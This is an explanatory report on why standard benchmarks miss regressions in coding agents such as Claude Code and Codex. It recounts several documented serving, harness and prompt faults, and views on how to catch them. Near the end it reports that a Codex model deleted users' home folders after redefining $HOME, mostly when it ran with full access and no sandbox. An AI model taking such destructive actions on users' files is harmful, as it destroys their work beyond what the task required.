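# Can standard language model evaluations catch regressions in coding agent products?

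## What a coding agent product consists of and how it is tested

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work for a user. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it finishes the job or needs an answer from the user. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A coding agent product consists of the model, a harness, default settings, and the servers that run the model. The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools and carries out the model's tool calls.

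Developers change all of these parts constantly, and some changes cause a regression, meaning that the product becomes worse than its earlier version at something users need. The standard way to look for regressions is an offline evaluation, in which developers run the new version on a fixed set of tasks, outside real use, and score the results. In 2025 and 2026, several regressions in coding agents got past such evaluations and reached users. Whether better testing of the same kind would have stopped them depends on which parts of the product the tests exercise and what they score.

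### One request, step by step

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Agent loop* describes how an agent handles a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The harness sends the model the request, the system prompt (the maker's standing instructions) and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, in this case to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the source file and its test file, and the harness returns their contents. The model next requests an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, telling the user that the bug is fixed.

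OpenAI's Codex sends the model much more than the user's request, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows. It sends instructions written for the particular model and a list of tools: a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search, and any tools the user has connected. It then adds a message about permissions, such as which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask first, followed by the user's standing instructions, the current directory, and finally the request. OpenAI's server arranges these pieces and controls the content of the system message, so part of the prompt can change without an update on the user's machine.

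Each further call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, with every earlier tool call and its output. To avoid repeating computation, the server reuses its earlier work whenever the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Small mistakes can prevent this reuse. Bolin reports that when Codex first supported user-connected tools, it listed them in an inconsistent order, so the server had to process prompts from scratch even though nothing substantive had changed.

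A long session eventually fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. The harness then performs compaction, replacing the conversation with a shorter stand-in, usually a summary. Codex does this automatically past a set threshold, and so does Claude Code. Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost.

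### The layers where a change can do harm

Every step of that request passes through parts that different teams change on different schedules.

| Layer | What it determines | A change that could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model learned in training | A new model with different habits, such as longer answers |
| Harness code | The loop, the tools, the permission checks | A rewritten tool for editing files |
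| System prompt | The maker's standing instructions | One added line about the length of replies |
| Default settings | What users get if they choose nothing | Less reasoning before each answer |
| Context handling | How much of the session the model still sees | Dropping old reasoning to save money |
| Serving software and hardware | How servers route requests and pick each word | A faster but approximate calculation |

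Users know least about the bottom row. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each needs its own optimizations, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025. Anthropic aims for equally good answers on all of them. OpenAI reviewed the software between a Codex user and the hardware and found many feature flags, which are switches that let engineers turn a piece of code on or off. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team removed more than 60 of them and was removing 80 more. Ten independent switches allow 1,024 configurations, so "the current version" of such a product can refer to many different configurations.

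The harness changes much faster than the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the releases of five open-source harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Some updates install automatically with at most an on-screen notice, and users who notice a decline afterwards usually blame the model.

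### How SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench grade an agent

Most published scores for coding agents come from a few public benchmarks. The most influential is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. On GitHub, users report bugs and request features as "issues", and developers submit changes as "pull requests". The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each developer's fix and kept only the pull requests where the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

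For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the developer's fix or the tests that came with it. The agent writes a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests, of which a typical task has about 50, passed before the patch and must still pass after it. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved.

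Companies more often quote SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that three human annotators checked each candidate task for a clear description and fair tests, though some flawed tasks remain. The annotators judged that an experienced engineer could solve about 90% of the 500 tasks in under an hour each. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists later versions of SWE-bench that cover other programming languages and longer, harder work.

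Terminal-Bench gives an agent a job to do on a computer, such as compiling a program, training a small model or repairing a broken configuration, whereas SWE-bench starts from a bug report. Version 2.0 has 89 handwritten tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of each task: an instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment in which the agent works), a test script, and a sample solution showing that the task can be done. The agent doesn't have to produce a patch, because the script checks whether the job is done, regardless of how the agent did it.

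Both benchmarks summarize a run as the share of tasks solved. For SWE-bench this share is called the resolve rate, while Terminal-Bench users mostly call it the pass rate or accuracy. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, a pass rate of 58.33%. Solving one more task would have raised the pass rate by almost three percentage points.

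An agent's results can vary between attempts, so testers must also decide how to count attempts when scoring it. Pass@1 is the expected share of tasks solved when the agent gets one try at each. Testers can estimate it from a single run of the benchmark or, better, from the average of several. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds. If the chance of success on one try is p and the tries are independent, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k can hide a regression. If a change lowers p from 0.6 to 0.5, pass@1 falls by ten percentage points, but pass@5 falls only from about 99% to 97%. Brand and Denain recommend pass@1 because users normally get one try. Some harnesses write several solutions internally and submit the best, which makes the distinction between the two scores less clear.

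The harness affects the score in other ways too. Brand and Denain cite a rise in Claude 3.7's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2% after a switch to a custom harness. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard therefore lists pairs of model and agent, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Some of those agents also adjust the model's reasoning effort, the setting for how much reasoning it does before acting, in ways an outside tester cannot see or correct.

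### The path to release

Benchmarks are one check among several. Practice differs between companies, but Anthropic has described its own. Before changing how it serves Claude, Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers make spot checks. The change then goes to a "canary", a small group that gets the new version first while the team watches for problems. If nothing alarming turns up, Anthropic releases it to everyone. For changes to Claude Code itself, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) also mentions code review by people and by software, unit tests, end-to-end tests and dogfooding, in which staff use the product for their daily work.

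*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. The developer paddo (2026) describes the review sequence in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a fresh instance reads the change. Several agents look for bugs, and others vote on what they find. A security check and a required set of automated tests can each block the change. A classifier then rates the risk, and human approval depends on that rating, according to *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026). The stated aim is to minimize human review time without increasing reverts (withdrawn changes) or incidents (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*).

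By that measure, the process works. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to withdraw fell by more than 40%. But a team only withdraws a change after somebody notices the harm. paddo also worries that every reviewer comes from the same model family. In paddo's own logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. Those are one developer's records, but the proportion is hard to dismiss.

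Code review and unit tests suit some layers of the product better than others. A unit test gives a function a known input and compares the output with the right answer. This works well for the part of the harness that applies an edit to a file, but a new sentence in the system prompt has no right answer to compare with. Its effect appears only when a model works through real tasks with it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that conventional tests cannot catch regressions of this sort, and they suspect that cost keeps benchmarks out of the automatic checks on each change. Their suspicion is plausible because, at Codex's pace of release, attempting each of the 500 Verified tasks once for every version would take about 6,200 agent sessions a week.

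Staff who use the product themselves, a practice called dogfooding, notice some irritations that tests don't measure. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026) writes that dogfooding is compulsory on the Claude Code team and that new ideas go to internal users as prototypes before anyone plans them in detail. Dogfooding catches more problems when the staff's work and settings closely resemble the customers'.

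### Is the model better, or is this version worse?

A benchmark score can serve two purposes that call for different experiments. Someone choosing between models wants to know which is more capable, so the tester keeps the harness fixed and varies the model. Pi and colleagues did this with Terminus 2, a minimal agent that comes with Terminal-Bench and gives every model the same plain terminal. Their training raised one model's score from 3.4% to 27.4%, a gain large enough to detect easily.

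To find out before release whether an update makes a coding agent worse, a team has to keep everything else fixed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues set up such a comparison for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They ran 35 successive releases with the same model, hosted on their own server, and gave each release the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The differences between versions are usually small, and a total can hide them. If an update breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others, the resolve rate doesn't change, but the product is worse for users who depended on the first ten. In an early test of two models, Jimenez and colleagues found that similar totals can come from very different sets of solved tasks. One model solved 110 tasks and the other 91, but the first solved only 42% of the tasks that the second did.

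Ranking models and checking a release also call for different tasks. A task that every model solves is useless for ranking, but it has some value in a release check because a failure is a clear sign of a problem. It may still miss a mild decline, since the agent can get slightly worse and still solve an easy task.

### Correctness, efficiency and interaction

Resolve rate measures correctness, so it falls when an agent solves fewer tasks than before. An agent can also become less efficient, using more time, tool calls or tokens (the units of text by which providers measure usage) to reach the same result. In the Qwen Code experiment, the resolve rate did not improve significantly over the 35 releases, while later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. A leaderboard that ranks agents by resolve rate does not show this difference, but customers pay more for the later versions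 or reach a usage limit sooner.

Regressions in how an agent interacts with its user are harder to score. A benchmark task consists of a single instruction, whereas users interrupt a coding agent, correct it, change their minds and come back later. An agent that forgets what the user said earlier, repeats itself or explains its work confusingly may still write code that passes the tests. These faults appear in the trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls and edits, which a grader that runs tests on the final files doesn't check. Tibo describes a case from Codex in which the model sometimes deleted a whole file and rewrote it after an edit failed to apply. The result was correct if the rewrite succeeded, but a user who interrupted between the two steps was left without the file.

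Improving one of these qualities can also worsen another. Lower reasoning effort makes an agent faster and cheaper, but usually somewhat worse on hard problems. If an update makes lower effort the default, a developer making dozens of trivial edits may welcome it, while one working on a difficult bug will experience it as a regression.

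## Documented regressions in Claude Code and Codex

The most detailed accounts of regressions in coding agents come from the companies that make the agents. Anthropic has published two postmortems (engineers' reports on a failure), and OpenAI has published one investigation of Codex. These accounts are the best available evidence because only the companies have the full logs. But the companies choose what to disclose, and they seldom say how many users a fault affected. These cases also do not show how often other companies' agents get worse.

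### Claude, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It eventually traced them to three faults in its serving systems that overlapped in time and caused different symptoms.

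The earliest regression was a routing error. From August 5, Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers being prepared for a context window of one million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests over servers, that misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints had jumped on the day of the change, but the team didn't immediately connect the two.

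About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, even with an error rate of 0.8%, because a coding agent calls the model many times. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 45 calls would be enough for a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the calls weren't independent, because the routing was "sticky": after a server had answered one request, follow-ups tended to go to the same server. Some users therefore got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, so conflicting reports about Claude's quality could all have been accurate. The error was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through another company's cloud, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

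On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the servers that run Claude on Google's TPU chips. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

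Anthropic came to understand the problem in stages. It first attributed 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 to a rollout of serving software, in a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. On September 9, Anthropic listed two faults on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. It added another affected model three days later and published the full postmortem on September 17.

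### How a compiler bug removed the likeliest token

The remaining fault lay in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. It took the longest to understand.

When Claude writes, it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Before each pick, the server ranks the tokens and, to avoid nonsense, keeps only the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The models are too big for a single chip, so many chips have to work together on the ranking.

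Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the TPU works more naturally with 32-bit ones, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. The extra precision can change how tokens rank. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009 tie at 16 bits but not at 32. When different steps ranked the tokens differently, the most likely token could drop out. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 in the case where randomness is switched off, and had added a workaround.

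In late August 2025, engineers deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut that finds the most likely tokens quickly by tolerating errors among the least likely ones, which should be harmless. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. For example, if Claude gives a closing bracket a 95% probability of being the next token in a line of code and the shortcut drops the bracket, Claude has to choose from the tokens that share the other 5%.

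Engineers had trouble reproducing the bug because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic withdrew the rewrite for the small model Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems with Opus 3 that fit the pattern. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the rewrite there as well. The company then switched to an exact version of the calculation, which had become efficient enough to use. Anthropic confirmed the bug only for Haiku 3.5, so it is unclear how much the bug contributed to complaints about coding.

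Anthropic's usual pre-release checks stopped none of the three faults, and its postmortem gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a run can contain a corrupted step and still end in a correct answer. The evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic admits relying on them too heavily. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred. The company also had no clear way to link a rise in complaints to a particular change.

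The evaluations also missed the misrouting because the fault existed only in the live system. Even there it would have been hard to detect in early August, when a run of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks through the public service would have contained about four tasks' worth of misrouted requests. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and built evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

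### Codex, October 2025

Public complaints about Codex increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. OpenAI investigated, although the team had seen no problem in its own use of the product or in its main metrics. According to Tibo, a group of engineers with no other duties spent a working week thinking of possible causes and either rejecting or fixing each one.

The company also moved all its staff onto the same setup as its customers. It extended the /feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the machine that produced it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

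The engineers found no single large cause. They did find several small ones:

- **Older hardware.** The team trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention to details of each request, such as the software version, the time of day and the type of machine. It also ran evaluations on every type of hardware. The evaluations showed slightly worse results on some older machines, and the retention data gave this some support. OpenAI took those machines out of service.
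- **Repeated compaction.** A growing share of sessions used compaction, and evaluations confirmed that the agent did worse the more often it happened within a session. Codex had sometimes been summarizing its own summaries. The team changed that and added a warning about long conversations.
- **A sampling bug.** Codex restricts which tokens the model may produce so that its output fits a required format. A mistake in this code led to token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and some answers switched language in mid-sentence. In one example an English explanation ended in Korean. OpenAI put the share of affected sessions below 0.25%.
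- **Longer waits.** Users said that tasks took longer, while OpenAI's own measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying commands with longer and longer time limits. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent.

Compaction is hard to classify as a regression. It encouraged people to hold longer conversations, in which Codex performed worse. A user could therefore see a real decline because people were using Codex differently, even with no new fault in the code.

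OpenAI also evaluated every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onward, and two months of changes to the prompts, and found no regression in either. It found that web search was not to blame and that two stray newline characters in the model's input made no difference. It is still uncertain whether the small causes it did find together explain what users had complained about, because OpenAI examined them separately and did not estimate their combined effect.

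### A Codex fault that the investigation missed

The versions that OpenAI tested in October included 0.43.0, which was released on October 1 and contained a serious fault that stayed in the product until January 2026. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch, the developer who tracked down the fault, traces it to a change made on September 30.

For security, the change made Codex delete certain environment variables when it started. Environment variables are settings that a program inherits from the program that launched it. Two of the deleted variables, LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on macOS, tell a program where to find shared libraries. Removing them is a common precaution because attackers can use them to load a malicious library. But Codex runs the user's tests and scripts as subprocesses, so those tests and scripts no longer received the variables either.

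The fault often caused no crash, and Codex gave no warning of it. A Python script would load a slow mathematics library instead of the fast one it needed, and a program meant for a graphics processor might run on the ordinary processor. In johnzfitch's benchmark, a matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds inside Codex with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, or about 11 times as long. For some work on graphics processors, johnzfitch reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirms slowdowns of more than ten times and thanks johnzfitch for the investigation.

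OpenAI's developers had little chance of seeing the fault while they worked on the program. OpenAI's *fix* shows that the deletion ran only in the release builds that customers install, not in the debug builds that programmers use, where it would have interfered with debugging. In December 2025 an engineer had repaired a different fault in the same start-up code, and the note on that *fix* records that it also appeared in a release build but not in a development build. OpenAI had not added the precaution in response to a known security problem. The change that introduced it, labelled *feat* (for "feature"), made it an option that users could switch on.

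johnzfitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged the repair within a day or so. The fault had been in the product for 100 days. It cannot explain the complaints that began in September, before version 0.43.0 existed, and nobody has published a count of the users whose tools depended on these variables. Most probably had no such tools. Still, OpenAI's evaluations had covered the faulty version and found it as good as its neighbors. An evaluation can only reveal a fault of this kind if its tasks use libraries that the program finds through those variables.

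The staff switched to the customers' setup in late October, three weeks after the fault began. That should have exposed them to it, but it evidently didn't lead to a diagnosis. Using the same build as customers isn't enough if employees' computers are set up differently.

### Claude Code, January 26 to 28, 2026

Claude Code also regressed later that month, when Anthropic introduced a fault in the harness on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. An engineer on the Claude Code team confirmed this in a brief public message and advised users to update. The message was part of a discussion about an outside tracker that benchmarked the product daily.

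The message doesn't describe the fault or say what share of users it affected. It includes thanks to people who reported the problem and says the team rolled back the change as soon as they found the problem, so it's unclear whether users or Anthropic noticed first. The case is useful mainly for its dates, because an independent test was running at the time and its results can be compared with a known fault.

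### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code began growing again in early March 2026. On April 23, Anthropic publicly attributed them to three changes to the product and none to the model or its servers.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal evaluations, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, and it let customers do more work within their usage limits. Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile and explained the change in a message inside the product.

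Users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic responded by making the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. On April 7, after 34 days, the company restored high effort as the default and called the change the wrong trade-off. Anthropic's evaluations had shown a small drop in performance before the change shipped, so InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is wrong to say that they failed to catch any of the three problems. Anthropic knew about the drop but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

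The next change caused unintended damage. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an earlier edit. Keeping all of it takes little compute while the server still has its work on the prompt cached. After an hour without activity, Claude Code's cache expires and the server has to process the entire conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, cited by InfoQ, gave the extreme case of a 900,000-token conversation, where a single message after an hour's break could use up a noticeable part of a customer's limit. On March 26 Anthropic therefore shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session.

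A bug removed Claude's older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Each request made the server keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that started a new turn, and Claude lost its reasoning about the current step too. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

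The bug also cost users money, because the deletions kept changing the prompt and the server could no longer reuse its cached work. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026) is one such complaint. Cherny replied to it on April 12 that one of the main causes was people returning to very long sessions after the cache had expired. Anthropic added the bug to that explanation in its postmortem eleven days later.

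This change had passed all of Anthropic's usual checks, from code review to dogfooding. It caused problems only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so benchmark tasks, which start fresh and run without a break, would never trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10, after 15 days.

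Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. With access to all the relevant code repositories, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but the testers already knew the code had a bug, and a single success doesn't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise.

The last of the three changes added a length limit to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic shipped the instruction with the new model on April 16.

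While investigating the complaints, engineers ran an ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and testing the results on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20, after four days. According to the postmortem, the instruction did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, which makes it harder to blame the word limit alone. The postmortem also doesn't give the number of evaluations in the broader set. A 3% drop on one of fifty evaluations would be weaker evidence than a 3% drop on one of five, because it would be more likely to occur by chance.

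Users could hardly tell these changes apart. Between March 26 and April 7, a user could have both the lower effort and the missing reasoning, while someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle had neither. None of the three changes was active for six days after April 10, and then the word limit took effect. Anthropic describes the overall effect as broad and inconsistent degradation, much as it had in September. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems customers described, even though one user had analyzed thousands of session logs and published the results.

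Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will release any change that might sacrifice intelligence for another benefit gradually, after a waiting period.

### Codex, June and July 2026

The clearest comparable case since then is a fault that made Codex use up customers' allowances too quickly. On June 25, 2026, developers noticed that a single message could use up their entire five-hour allowance. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) recounts what followed. Tibo, who leads Codex, first suspected that a fraud-detection system had mislabeled some accounts. On June 30, the investigation instead found that Codex had been reviewing code automatically too often, splitting tasks into too many subtasks, and retrying failed requests in the background.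 It had also been displaying some usage under the wrong heading. OpenAI withdrew the changes responsible and reset everyone's allowance twice.

OpenAI listed the problem as a minor incident that ended on June 29, after three days, according to Pulsetic's copy of its status page, *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026). But Vaughan (2026) reports that some users' quotas were still running down quickly in July, and describes one subscriber whose usage jumped from 9% to 70% of the quota with no visible activity and then reached 100% in under six minutes.

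None of this necessarily affects the quality of the code, and an agent that reviews its work too often may solve slightly more tasks. Huxiu blames the Codex team's practice of having whoever is closest to a problem fix it immediately, which leaves less time for testing. This explanation is plausible, but the causes of the individual faults don't prove it.

In July, Codex users also reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux (Tibo), who explained that the model would try to redefine $HOME, the variable that points to the user's personal folder, to make a temporary folder, and would then delete the personal folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. OpenAI investigated only a handful of reports, and its explanation gives no rate of such deletions for earlier models. The deletions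 were harmful but may not have been a regression, so the table below leaves them out.

### The faults compared

| Fault | Layer | Exposure | Duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | Serving | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once | August 5 to September 4, 2025; longer on some clouds | Users' reports, then an investigation |
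| Claude: corrupted output | Serving | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Up to 8 days from August 25, 2025 | The same investigation |
| Claude: top-k compiler bug | Serving | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests | Late August to September 4, 2025 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3) | The same investigation; users' reports for Opus 3 |
| Codex: older hardware | Serving | Not published | Not published | Evaluations on each type of hardware, with some support from retention data |
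| Codex: repeated compaction | Context handling | Sessions with several compactions | Gradual | Users' feedback, which evaluations confirmed |
| Codex: sampling bug | Serving | Under 0.25% of sessions | Not published | Investigation of users' reports |
| Codex: deleted environment variables | Harness code | Users whose tools needed the variables; number unknown | 100 days, October 1, 2025 to January 9, 2026 | One user's investigation |
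| Claude Code: January fault | Harness code | Not published | 2 days, January 26 to 28, 2026 | Unclear |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | Default settings | Users who kept the default | 34 days, March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Evaluations showed a small cost before release; complaints led to the reversal |
| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | Context handling | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 15 days, March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Users' reports |
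| Claude Code: word limit | System prompt | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 4 days, April 16 to 20, 2026 | A broader evaluation, run because of complaints |
| Codex: excessive usage | Harness code and usage accounting | Not published | From June 25, 2026; fixes by June 30, but reports continued into July | Users' reports |

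## Five views on how such regressions should be caught

Engineers found most of these faults through users' complaints, sometimes weeks after the faults had reached the product. People who build and use coding agents draw different lessons from this. Some want better offline evaluations. Others would rather measure live use, rely on skilled people who use the product every day, or leave the measuring to outsiders. A fifth group doubts that many of the reported declines were regressions.

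### Better offline evaluations

On this view, testing before release is the right method and companies have done too little of it. Claude Code's word limit is a good example, because it passed the evaluations that Anthropic ran before release and a broader set then showed a drop. Besides the broader evaluations and gradual releases that Anthropic promised in April 2026, it announced three further measures:

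- Anthropic will continue its ablations of the system prompt, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- An instruction meant for one model should reach only that model. Anthropic has added this rule to the file of standing instructions that Claude reads when it works on the company's code.
- The automated code reviewer will see more of the company's repositories.

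These commitments are about process. Anthropic did not say how small a drop the new evaluations should be able to detect, or how large a drop would stop a release.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, but none of them runs the agent on representative coding tasks or sets a limit on tokens or tool calls. One change, described in its title as removing a redundant check and adding tests, also altered how the harness translates the model's tool requests. It passed every automated test, but the researchers link it to a fall in the resolve rate. They propose running each version of the agent on a set of tasks and comparing its resolve rate, token use and tool calls with those of earlier versions. They call this "non-functional agentic regression testing", and say that its absence may not be the only cause of the declines they measured.

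Microsoft's VS Code team already does something similar for GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant in its editor. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) explains that the team wants benchmark results before it accepts any change that could alter the agent's behavior. A developer labels the proposed change, and an automated process builds that version, runs the benchmark and posts a link to the analysis. The team also wrote its own test suite, VSC-Bench, for work that public benchmarks cover poorly, such as multi-turn conversations and browser tasks.

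Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, object to scoring a whole session as pass or fail. Most of them work at Explyt, which makes a coding assistant, and they wanted to know what its users would experience. An agent that fails the final check may still have found the bug and recovered well from a mistake, and some tasks, such as writing documentation, have no natural pass or fail. In their benchmark, one language model plays the user and another reviews the entire trajectory. A nightly run compares the current version of the assistant with an earlier one and alerts the maintainers if the current version is worse.

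Some companies blame the public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, and OpenAI is building new evaluations. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Both companies mainly want to compare models, but their criticism also applies to release checks, because a model that has memorized the fix for a task may succeed even when a fault in the harness would have made it fail on unfamiliar work.

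### Measuring live use

One view is that regressions should be caught by measuring live use, because no test team can cover every combination of software version, settings, project and server that users collectively encounter every day. The Codex team took this approach in October 2025. According to Tibo, it wanted enough reports through the /feedback command to notice anything unusual on a particular cluster of servers or type of hardware. Users could mark a result as good, bad or a bug and add a comment. After the investigation, OpenAI set up a team to keep monitoring how Codex performs in real use.

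Cursor, which makes a code editor built around AI agents, has argued for this most explicitly. Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that even the best benchmarks only approximate real use, and that many bugs can be detected only at scale. Cursor runs A/B tests that give different users different versions of the harness, then compares speed, token use and how much of the agent's code is still in the project some time later. A language model also reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. Separate alerts warn engineers when a tool fails more often than usual with a given model.

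Their colleague Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says such measurements catch regressions that offline tests miss. Typically, the output "looks correct to a grader but feels worse to a developer". GitHub likewise calls benchmarks "just one signal among several" and combines them with usage metrics and online experiments. Kasper thinks public benchmarks are useful for catching obvious regressions but are no longer enough to measure quality, so the VS Code team keeps evaluating a model with A/B tests and weekly reports after it goes live.

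None of these companies has given up offline evaluations, which are quick and put no customer at risk. They differ from the advocates of better evaluations mainly in which results they trust when offline and live results conflict. Jain, for example, defends Cursor's offline suite partly by arguing that its rankings follow live measurements more closely than public benchmarks do, which means Cursor judges its tests against live use.

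With this approach, some users have to receive a worse version before anyone can detect the problem. A gradual release exposes fewer users, but it also gives the company less data for detecting the decline.

### Skilled people who use the product every day

The Claude Code team is the best-known advocate of dogfooding. In an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu says that when a product can't do something the staff want, they fix it instead of finding a way around it. Some early customers also try new features before release and give blunt feedback. Anthropic releases a feature only after it reaches a set number of active users and a set level of retention inside the company. Wu reasons that people stop using an unpolished feature, so it fails to qualify.

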